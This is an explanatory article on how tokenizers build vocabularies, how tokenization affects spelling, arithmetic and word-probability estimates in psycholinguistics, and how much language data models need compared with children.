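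### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most language models use a version of byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation programs, which typically had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce other words. BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols.

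Sennrich and colleagues demonstrated it on a corpus of four words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The program spells out each word and adds an end marker, written here as "·". The letters "e" and "s" appear together nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". No pair is more frequent, so "es" becomes the first new token. The program then recounts all the pairs, treating "es" as one symbol, and joins the most frequent pair. If several pairs tie, it joins the one it encountered first.

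| Step | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now has 21 entries: ten letters, the end marker and ten merged tokens. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. "Newest" becomes one token and "widest" becomes three (wi, d, est·). "Lowest", which was not in the corpus, becomes "low" and "est·". A linguist would divide "lowest" in the same place, but BPE found the ending only because it was frequent. It produced "wi", which has no meaning, for the same reason.

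Current tokenizers do this with far more text, and usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A basic English letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter two, and a Chinese character three. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens and GPT-5's has 200,019. *The difference between tokens and words* reports that GPT-4's tokenizer keeps "trumpet" as a single token but splits "flugelhorn" into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". In its test of an English word list, 6,015 words were single tokens, 37,012 needed two and 26,283 needed three. The 6,015 are largely the most common words, so they make up much of any ordinary text. A word can also have different tokens in different positions. The token for "World" at the start of a sentence differs from the one for "world" in the middle, which includes the space before it.

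The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts for "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" and its translations. The following ratios are each sentence's token count divided by its word count.

| Language | Words | Tokens per word, GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| French | 12 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Russian | 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
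| Arabic | 9 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

In the English sentence, every word is one token, and the ratio is above 1 only because the comma and the full stop are also tokens. One sentence is a tiny sample, but the drop in the Arabic and Russian ratios from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows that the high figures come largely from the tokenizer rather than the languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, a rule such as "a token is about 0.85 words" would give more than three times the actual number of words in the Arabic sentence.

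### What a listener or reader takes in

Speech is continuous. A speaker's mouth moves towards the next sound while still making the current one, so the same consonant has a different acoustic pattern next to different vowels. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, point out that even dividing speech into phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language, is an idealisation. Phonemes combine into morphemes, the smallest parts with a meaning or grammatical function, such as "new" and "-est". Morphemes make up words, and words phrases.

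Chinese, unlike English, is written without spaces between words. Kiegeland and colleagues give the example 乒乓球拍卖完了. If the fourth character belongs with the fifth, the sentence means that the ping-pong ball auction is over. If it belongs with the third, the ping-pong paddles have sold out. A person can use the conversation so far to tell which meaning is intended, but a BPE tokenizer always splits the string the same way.

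Linguists do not agree on what a word is. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) lists definitions based on spelling, sound and grammar, which can give different answers. For example, "mother-in-law" is usually one word by grammar but several by sound.

Someone who knows the word "dog" can recognise it by ear, use it as a noun and connect it with the animal. A token in a text-only model starts as an entry in a list, and everything the model learns about it comes from the texts in which it occurs. Those texts are enough for the model to learn a good deal of grammar. Mumford describes a 2019 experiment by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, who recovered sentence structure with about 80 per cent accuracy from the word vectors of BERT, a model nobody had trained on grammar. He also notes that no one had found a neuron that responds to only one word. In the brain,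 too, a word seems to be a pattern of activity across many cells, so a vector is a better counterpart to it than a token's number in the list.

People also remember some phrases as wholes, such as "spill the beans", where the first words make the last one easy to predict. Most tokenizers cannot form a single token for such a phrase because they never join characters across a space. SuperBPE, a newer variant, can form such tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperBPE's tokens cover 6.16 bytes of English on average, compared with 4.57 for Llama 3's tokenizer.

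Estimates of how much information speech carries depend on what one counts. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey an average of about 39 bits a second. They multiplied syllables per second by the information in each syllable, given only the syllable before it. Longer context makes language more predictable and lowers the figure. At Barak's 200 tokens a minute and 4.57 bytes per token, a speaker produces about 15 bytes a second. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026), a small token model needed 0.94 bits per byte to predict ordinary written text. At that rate, speech would carry about 14 bits a second. For human behaviour more broadly, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated about 10 bits a second in 2024. They counted the choices people make in tasks such as typing and left out the far larger flow of signals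 from the senses.

### Spelling, arithmetic and rebuilt words

A model that receives "flugelhorn" as four tokens has no direct access to its letters. To count the l's, it must have learned from other texts that "fl" and "el" contain one each. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Byte Language Models* by training one family of models on tokens and another on bytes. On CUTE, a test of manipulating letters and words, the token models' score rose from 70 per cent at 200 million parameters to 81 per cent at 3 billion. The byte models scored over 99 per cent at every size.

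More scale therefore reduces these errors, though slowly in this range. Today's leading models are far larger, and they can also write a word out letter by letter in a chain of thought. Every English letter has its own token, so the model can then count the letters as separate tokens. A model that answers immediately still relies on spellings it has memorised.

Numbers cause a similar problem. GPT-4's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345 becomes "123" and "45", while 678 stays whole. To add the two numbers, the model must line up 678 with 345, which is split between two tokens. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better at addition when commas forced the groups to start from the right. The difference shrank in larger models, and having the model rewrite the numbers first also helped.

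For most other tasks, it matters little where the tokenizer cuts a word, because the model recombines the pieces. In a 2024 study, Guy Kaplan and colleagues found that the vector of a word's last token comes to represent the whole word, mainly in the early and middle layers. The same happened with misspelled words and with words split arbitrarily, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts".

Wang and colleagues found that a transformer can form such units without a tokenizer. They had a 1-billion-parameter byte model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position while copying several letters. They also averaged the vectors within short stretches of text, which cut the sequence to about a quarter of its length in 7 of the model's 28 layers. Without retraining,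 the model's scores on other tasks stayed close to normal. The same averaging badly hurt the performance of a token model, whose units had already been compressed once.

### Models without a tokenizer

If a transformer can build its own units, developers could in principle drop the tokenizer. The main obstacle is the extra computation, because English text has four to five times as many bytes as tokens, and a standard transformer reading bytes would run all its layers for each byte.

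Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduced this cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. A small model first estimates how uncertain the next byte is, using the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the predicted probability of byte v, and the sum runs over all 256 possible bytes. If H exceeds a threshold, a new patch begins. For example, after the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once "M" is there, the rest of "Mozart" is easy to predict, so those letters can share a patch. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer runs once per patch to process these vectors, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes.

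When trained with the same amount of computation, this design matched Llama 3 in models of up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training data. Longer patches let it use up to 50 per cent less computation when answering, but its scores were slightly lower.

H-Net, a 2025 design by Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu, needs no separate model to find the boundaries. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) explains that a module inside the network learns where to cut the text while the rest learns to predict it. Hwang and colleagues reported that H-Net outperformed a token-based transformer with the same data and computation. *SOMBRERO* (2026) argues that learned chunks have the strongest potential to benefit from scale because they put the fewest restrictions on what a token can be. Meta's Large Concept Models of 2024 use whole sentences as units and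 predict a vector for the next one. Meta reported that they handled new languages better than ordinary models of the same size, but models of the same size can use different amounts of computation.

Work from 2026 is less favourable to simpler byte models. Wang and colleagues used no built-in patches, although three quarters of their layers had a substitute for standard attention that needs less computation. The byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models given the same amount of training computation. Their advantage at equal size came largely from extra computation. A byte model runs its layers about four times as often for the same text, and running a token model's layers four times over removed most of the gap. The byte models had also received two training aids that the token models had not.

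Maliyawala and Lisal ran a smaller, more tightly controlled comparison. They trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, with amounts of training computation within about 2 per cent of each other. One model used tokens, and the other used fixed patches of four bytes. The token model needed 4.9 per cent fewer bits per byte for ordinary text and 9.3 per cent fewer for code. It also recalled 16.5 per cent of facts correctly, compared with 7 per cent for the byte model. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, scoring 53.7 per cent against 40 per cent. The byte model's disadvantage in predicting text more than halved between 2 and 10 billion bytes of training, so this single pair of runs is not enough to show how larger models would compare.

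They also found that an unfair test could reverse the result. The token model scored 0.600 bits per byte on code when both models had the same preceding text. Its score worsened to 0.843 when the test used passages longer than any it had trained on, which made the byte model appear better.

Limisiewicz and colleagues asked how long a token should be. They trained 988 models of the patch type, with average patches of 1 to 12 bytes, and looked for the best division of a computing budget between parameters and data. Let B be the number of bytes of training text, N the number of parameters, C the computation and T the average bytes per token. Their fitted exponents imply that the best ratio of text to parameters follows

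B/N ∝ C^(−0.05) × T^(−0.04)

so token length hardly affects it. If the length of a token doubles, the best number of bytes per parameter falls by about 3 per cent, but the best number of tokens per parameter falls by half. They therefore advise developers to count training data in bytes. The best token length also differed from what BPE produces and became shorter as computation grew. The usual token of four or five bytes is a convenient size for saving computation, and nothing in these results makes it a natural unit of language.

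The tokenizer thus limits transformers in spelling and some arithmetic, but both problems shrink as models get larger or use more computation. Developers can also remove the tokenizer and keep the transformer. *SOMBRERO* describes Bolmo, a byte-level model converted from one trained on tokens.

### Getting the probability of a word from its tokens

Psychologists test language models as models of human reading, which requires the probability of each word rather than each token. They calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the word's tokens, each given everything before it. If a model gives " fl" a probability of 0.01, then "ug" 0.2, "el" 0.9 and "horn" 0.95, the probability of " flugelhorn" is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0017. Researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of this probability, because they can add the tokens' surprisals to get the word's. In base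 2, the four tokens have surprisals of 6.6, 2.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, and the word has 9.2.

This calculation contains an error for many models, including the GPT family, because their tokens mark where a word begins, with a leading space, but not where it ends. In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, Oh and Schuler (2024) use the example "I was a matron in France". GPT-2's tokenizer splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the probability of " mat" includes every case in which the word is "matron".

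Suppose the model gives " mat" a probability of 0.01 and then gives "ron" a probability of 0.9. The usual method gives "mat" 0.01 and "matron" 0.009, which adds up to 0.019, although the model gave the two words only 0.01 together. If " mat" and "ron" were both certain, each word would get a probability of 1 and the total would be 2, but the probabilities of alternative outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

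Pimentel and Meister found the same error independently and derived the same correction:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after it) / P(a new word starts before it)

In the example, the probability that a new word starts after " mat" is 0.1, since the probability that "ron" comes next is 0.9. If a new word was certain to start at " mat", theonward calculation for the word "mat" is 0.01 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.001. The probability of "matron" stays at 0.009 if a new word is almost certain to follow it, so the probabilities of the two words now add up to 0.01.

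The correction also changes the probability of the following word. Suppose " in" had a probability of 0.05 after " mat" because "ron" was much more likely. A reader who can see the space after "mat" knows that "ron" is impossible. Dividing by 0.1 raises the probability of "in" to 0.5. The surprisal of "mat" rises from 6.6 to 10 bits and that of "in" falls from 4.3 to 1, so the total is unchanged but more of it belongs to "mat". The form of BPE that Sennrich and colleagues used does not have this problem, because "low·" and "low" are separate tokens.

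Kiegeland and colleagues consider the correction incomplete. A name at the start of a text has no space before it, so the method treats it as a different unit from the same name later in the text. Punctuation is also awkward because a comma can be part of a number, as in "1,000", or separate clauses, as in "end, he said". They propose that researchers first choose their units, whether morphemes, words or phrases, and then add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell each one.

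### Why better predictors fit readers worse

According to surprisal theory, less predictable words take longer to read. Researchers test a language model by predicting reading times from properties such as word length and frequency, then measuring how much adding the model's surprisal improves the prediction. In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but this trend has since reversed. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 13 models from two families on two datasets. Within each family, models that predicted the text better predicted reading times worse.

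The leading-space error does not explain why larger models fit reading times worse, because they did so with or without the correction. Correcting the error made the fit slightly worse in Oh and Schuler's tests and slightly better in Pimentel and Meister's, perhaps because they controlled for different properties of the words. Tokenization does affect the fit, however. In *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power* (Oh, 2024), a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens gave the best predictions of reading times among those compared. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) ruled out another explanation, that the test passages were in the models' training data. The effect persisted in models trained on text without those passages.

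A likelier cause is that large models have learned more than human readers know. In the 2022 study, they underestimated reading times especially for names. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found the effect strongest for the rarest words, which large models predict far more accurately than people do. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has memorised the answer assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", which many readers wouldn't expect. The amount of training also matters. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that for most models the fit to reading times peaked after about two billion training tokens.

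Oh and Linzen add that transformers retain the current text better than human readers do. When a passage repeats, models assign the repeated words probabilities near 1, but readers speed up much less than those probabilities imply. People also have trouble with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, while models predict only mild difficulty. Restricting a model to the last few words, or making it attend more to recent ones, makes its predictions fit reading times better.

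In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) expect reading times to follow simple statistics, such as a word's frequency or its probability given the previous word. Their explanation is that the eye often has to move on before the brain has fully worked out how the previous words fit together. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eye needs 110 to 150 milliseconds to prepare its next movement.

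In eye-tracking data from 470 readers, these two statistics generally correlated better with reading times than statistics based on longer sequences did. Across ten Pythia models compared at many stages of training, a model's surprisal tended to fit reading times best when its predictions most resembled the two simple statistics, and the fit declined as the model learned more complex patterns. This evidence is correlational, and memorised facts could also contribute to the decline.

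The pattern is also less general than the English results suggest. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese-language models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on identical text. The largest model improved predictions of total reading time more than twice as much as the smallest for readers of a detective novel, but less than a third as much for readers of short encyclopedia-style passages. The simple-statistics account fitted the encyclopedia passages and a set of news reports, but not the novel.

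Tokens can also be hard to match with words in Chinese. In the novel, only about half of the units had the same boundaries in the tokenizer's division as in the one used for the reading data. In 6.7 per cent of cases the boundaries crossed, as when one division had 这些 | 人才 ("these talents") and the other 这些人 | 才. Zhu and colleagues then had to merge the words before comparing anything.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies were wrong to use only a model's final prediction. The researchers passed vectors from inner layers straight to the model's last step, which turns them into word probabilities. Across 21 models, the best inner layers of the larger models fitted human data at least as well as smaller models did.

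Which layers fit best depended on the measure. For eye movements in one newspaper dataset, the improvement in fit averaged about 18 in the second fifth of the layers and 10 in the last fifth. In a slower task, where readers chose which of two words continued a sentence, the figures were about 4 and 32. Larger models usually have more layers, so researchers have more chances to find one that fits. Still, *Probing for Reading Times (2026)* supports the link between early layers and fast reading. Across five languages, vectors from early layers predicted initial reading time on a word better than surprisal did, while surprisal better predicted total reading time.

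A large model's final predictions are therefore a poor guide to what an average reader expects, mainly because they are more accurate than the reader's. This makes the model a poor copy of a human reader, but it does not show that the model lacks an ability.

### Do larger models match the brain better?

Studies of brain activity seem to disagree because they use different measures from the model. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used surprisal from 17 models to predict brain scans of people listening to stories or reading short passages. Larger models made worse predictions in both datasets, as they do for reading times. When Lin and Schuler averaged the scans across participants, the decline remained significant for the stories but not for the passages.

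Other researchers predict brain activity from the model's vectors, as Kumar and colleagues did with single heads, and have often found that larger models predict it better. Surprisal reduces everything the model has computed about a word to one number, which drops as the model gets better at predicting. A vector has hundreds or thousands of entries and can keep information about grammar and meaning even when the word was easy to predict.

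Kuribayashi and colleagues warn that larger models also tend to have longer vectors, which give a regression more numbers to work with, and that this alone could explain some of their apparent advantage. The improvement also levels off. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding (2026)* used four Qwen2.5 models to predict the brain activity of nine people reading stories. The model with 1.5 billion parameters did clearly worse than the one with 3 billion, but the models with 7 and 14 billion did only about as well as the 3-billion one, despite their longer vectors.

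## How much more language does a transformer need than a child?

Developers train leading language models on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime. Sceptics of scaling often take this as evidence that transformers learn in an inferior way. The size of the gap depends on whose experience one counts and what the learner is supposed to know at the end.

### Words heard and tokens used

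In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank gave upper and lower bounds for how much language a person takes in. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A child in a home with little talk hears about 100,000 a month, or 6 million by age five. By age 20, the lower bound is about 30 million words and the upper bound is about 400 million, which includes reading two or three books a week for much of 10 to 15 years. Other estimates fall within this range. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million words by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age.

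Developers count training text in tokens rather than words, and *Reading Without a Reader* assumes 1.3 tokens per English word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Frank's figure of 500 billion is roughly the size of the dataset OpenAI assembled. Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 in 2025.

| Person | Words | Tokens | GPT-3's multiple | Kimi K2's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
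| Five-year-old, little talk | 6 million | 7.8 million | 38,000 | 2 million |
| Five-year-old, much talk | 60 million | 78 million | 3,800 | 200,000 |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | 130 million | 2,300 | 120,000 |
| 20-year-old, little talk, no reading | 30 million | 39 million | 7,700 | 400,000 |
| 20-year-old, much talk and reading | 400 million | 520 million | 580 | 30,000 |

The choice of which person to compare with the model changes the multiple by a factor of almost 70. The conversion from tokens to words matters much less, at least in English, where using 1.2 tokens per word instead of 1.3 would raise every multiple by 8 per cent. The multiples would fall to about a third of their size at 3.8 tokens per word, the rate for the Arabic sample sentence with GPT-4's tokenizer, although an Arabic-speaking child hears no more language than an English-speaking one.

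The multiples also depend on the choice of model. Kimi K2's are about 50 times GPT-3's because it was trained on that much more text. The table therefore shows how much text developers chose to use, which may be far more than a transformer needs for any particular ability.

### How much text grammar takes

Kimi K2 can write computer programs and answer questions about contract law, which no five-year-old can do. Frank also points out that researchers often test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. It is fairer to pick one ability and ask how much text a model needs to acquire it.

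BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training a model on at most 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Individual people choose the expected sentence about 90 per cent of the time.

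*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from the competition and related work. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored highest, with 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. It is a transformer that learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, as well as the next word from the text before it. GPT-2, trained only to predict the next token, reached 75 per cent with 100 million words.

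That is about as good as a model of similar size trained on far more data. According to *Reading Without a Reader*, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters scored 74 per cent after training on 300 billion tokens, or about 2,300 times as many words. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters scored 81 per cent. The test set-ups may differ slightly, and GPT-2 went through its text several times, but most of the extra text evidently did little to improve scores on this kind of grammar.

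Models do worse on harder constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming such questions, and increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

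Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn such rules from what they hear unless they were born with constraints specific to language. The competition's organisers conclude in a review (Wilcox et al., 2025) that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a cognitively plausible way. Bazin and colleagues are more doubtful. They think the results do not refute Chomsky's argument, and that the failures of current models do not prove it either.

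Transformers seem to need more text to learn new tasks from instructions or a few examples than to learn basic grammar. Frank's example of such a task is a child learning the rules of a new board game at school. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that 100 million words were too few for models to learn reliably from examples in a prompt. They cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads, which help with this, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 32 to 64 times what a five-year-old hears in a talkative home. This multiple is a minimum, since a model needs more than induction heads to learn a game, but it is far below Kimi K2's 200,000.

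Progress in the competition has been uneven. In 2025 a diffusion model, which learns by filling in varying amounts of hidden text, won on language tasks in the 100-million-word track. It scored 58.4 out of 100, ahead of GPT-2's 55.4 but behind the 63.0 of the best GPT-BERT version, which the organisers trained as a baseline. In the 10-million-word track, the winner's training concentrated on tokens that were hard for it to predict. It scored 58.3, against 57.3 for GPT-BERT and 49.1 for GPT-2.

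In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues report the public leaderboard of the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. Their own model, developed by an autonomous AI research system, led with 42.25. This score averages nine measures, including how well a model predicts reading times, so it is neither a percentage of English mastered nor comparable with the 2025 scores. The ten models they list scored between 67 and 73 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, but only 36 to 41 per cent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5. From ten million words, these models learned a good deal of grammar but almost nothing about how objects behave.

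### The data that comes through the eyes

Children learn how objects behave largely by looking at and handling them. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that word counts are therefore misleading. In the interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, or 10¹⁵ bytes by age four. He put the text used to train a language model at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much.

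LeCun has since used a much lower figure for vision, about one megabyte a second through the optic nerve, as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes. He rounds this up to 10¹⁴, which is also his new figure for a large model's training text. His estimate of the child's advantage has fallen from fiftyfold to none, mainly because he lowered his figure for the optic nerve. His text figure is also close to the size of Kimi K2's training data, about 7 × 10¹³ bytes at 4.57 bytes per token.

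By age 30, a person who is awake 70 per cent of the time has taken in about 0.8 petabytes (8 × 10¹⁴ bytes) of visual data, assuming the optic nerves carry 10 megabits a second, which is towards the upper end of common estimates. That is nearly 12 times the size of Kimi K2's training text. Estimates based on the receptors in the eye are far higher, but the retina discards most of that signal before it reaches the brain.

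Even the data that gets through is very repetitive. At a megabyte a second, a child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour receives 3.6 gigabytes, about as many bytes as 6,000 novels, and learns almost nothing from them. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* replies that internet text is repetitive too, and that repetition helps a learner find out what matters. Both points are reasonable, and they make the byte count less useful, because the same number of bytes can contain very different amounts to learn.

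People who are blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument, because they receive no data from the optic nerve yet learn to speak and reason as well as others. Brodsky quotes LeCun's answer in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, which is that "for blind children, it's touch". Touch may well be enough to learn about solid objects, but its nerves probably carry much less data than the optic nerves, so the number of bytes cannot be what matters most. Deaf children who grow up with sign language also become fluent, although they can take in a sign only while watching the signer.

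Some researchers have trained models on what a child sees and hears. The SAYCam project put head-mounted cameras on three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months and collected about 400 hours of recordings. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours from one of these children to train a model to match video frames with the words spoken at the time. The model learned to link words with objects and recognised new examples of those objects, as *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) recounts. Sixty-one hours is less than half a per cent of a four-year-old's waking life, so some word learning needs neither much data nor built-in knowledge of language.

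*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to all three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech. But *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how robust and general such learning is. Matching nouns to pictures is also a small part of knowing a language. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that these models' training is so different from how children learn that they cannot support conclusions about human learning.

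The recordings also show that the task is hard because parents often name things that are out of view or hard to pick out in a cluttered scene. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, therefore gave a model a bias towards treating the scene as a set of lasting objects, which many psychologists think infants are born with. It chose the right picture 2.6 percentage points more often than Vong's model. This suggests that the bias helps, but the gain is tiny compared with a data gap of several orders of magnitude.

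Training on images as well as text has not helped in BabyLM either. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry that did so beat the organisers' baselines. But few teams entered, and they had to use captioned photographs, which lack most of what a child gets from moving around and picking things up.

If LeCun is right about the senses, people are less efficient learners than the word counts suggest, and models need other kinds of data. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. That conclusion does not rule out transformers, which can also learn from video.

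### Conversation and choice

Children also talk with the people they learn language from. A parent simplifies sentences, responds to mistakes and talks about whatever the child is looking at. Frank counts this interaction among the likely reasons children learn efficiently, and notes that human feedback probably helped turn language models into useful chatbots.

In 2025, the BabyLM challenge tested a version of learning through conversation by letting a larger model act as a teacher. In the winning entry, the student model continued a story, the teacher scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. The student scored 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below an ordinary GPT-2 trained on text alone. No entry with a teacher beat the best entries without one. A language model that grades stories is a poor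 substitute for a parent, so the experiment is better evidence about current methods than about the value of conversation.

The style of the training text seems to matter little to these models. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues see this as a sign that models and children learn by different computations. But children may not depend on simplified speech either. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, adults rarely speak directly to young children, who still learn the language.

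Children may also have an advantage because they choose what to pay attention to. When researchers gave models easy texts first and harder ones later, the models did not consistently improve. Choosing texts based on the model's own progress helped more, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used such a method. It beat GPT-BERT by only one point, which suggests that choosing well among 10 million words still leaves a model far short of a child.

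### What the genome could contain

Hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution shaped the human brain, so a newborn might correspond to a model that has already finished most of its training.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge a child can inherit. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, estimates that the genome holds about 700 megabytes of information, while a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes up around 12 gigabytes. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body. At five bits each, the cortex's 78 trillion synapses hold some 49 terabytes, 70,000 times as much as the genome, so nearly all of their settings must come from development and experience. Genes also cannot contain the vocabulary of a particular language, since a baby can learn whichever one it hears.

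A good learning procedure would need much less than 700 megabytes, however. The code that defines and trains a transformer fits in a few kilobytes. Evolution could have supplied useful connections between brain regions, rules for changing synapses and an early interest in faces and voices without storing any facts about the world. This is more like choosing an architecture and training method than like pretraining. If children's efficiency comes from this, more parameters and text would not reproduce it, but a better learning procedure might.

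### More computation on the same text

Researchers can look for such a procedure by fixing the amount of text but not limiting computation. The simplest approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes quickly faded.

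Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, got much further with 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is within the human range. With ordinary training, too many passes or parameters eventually made predictions on new text worse, because the model fitted the details of its training text too closely. The remedy was weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling parameters towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. Larger models then always predicted better, and their error followed the formula

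L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays. By this formula, even an infinitely large model would have an error of 3.43, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 3.2 per cent. The limit is an extrapolation from models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

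Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the limit. For an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, the estimated limit was 3.27, or a typical probability of 3.8 per cent. Using more and larger models should match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. Kim and colleagues then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the group's improvement. The finished model therefore doesn't need to be large, as long as the training makes good use of the text. In a separate test, they took models that already had general training and trained them further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A group of these models did better than a conventionally trained model given 73 billion.

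Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, slightly more than a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard. They saved many versions of the model during training, had each new version learn partly from the previous one, and combined the versions' predictions. After 960 passes through the data, the combination predicted text as well as a standard model trained on 12.9 times as much text. A simpler group of eight models had already achieved a tenfold gain. On three sets of test questions the average gain was 16-fold, but the combined model correctly answered only 49 per cent of the easier questions in a school science test.

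Rewriting the text also helps. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), another model paraphrased every document 32 times, which had the same effect as 1.48 times as much data. Inserting explanations that link one part of a document to the next raised this to 1.8 times. The model that wrote the added text had trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge, although Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that not all of it does.

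These methods need far more repetition than a child gets. The 2024 round of BabyLM did not limit passes over the training data, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries with more training computation tended to score higher. The organisers have since capped training at about ten passes, partly because they consider hundreds of repeats unlike anything in childhood. People do revisit their memories, which might serve a similar purpose, but nobody knows how many passes that equals.

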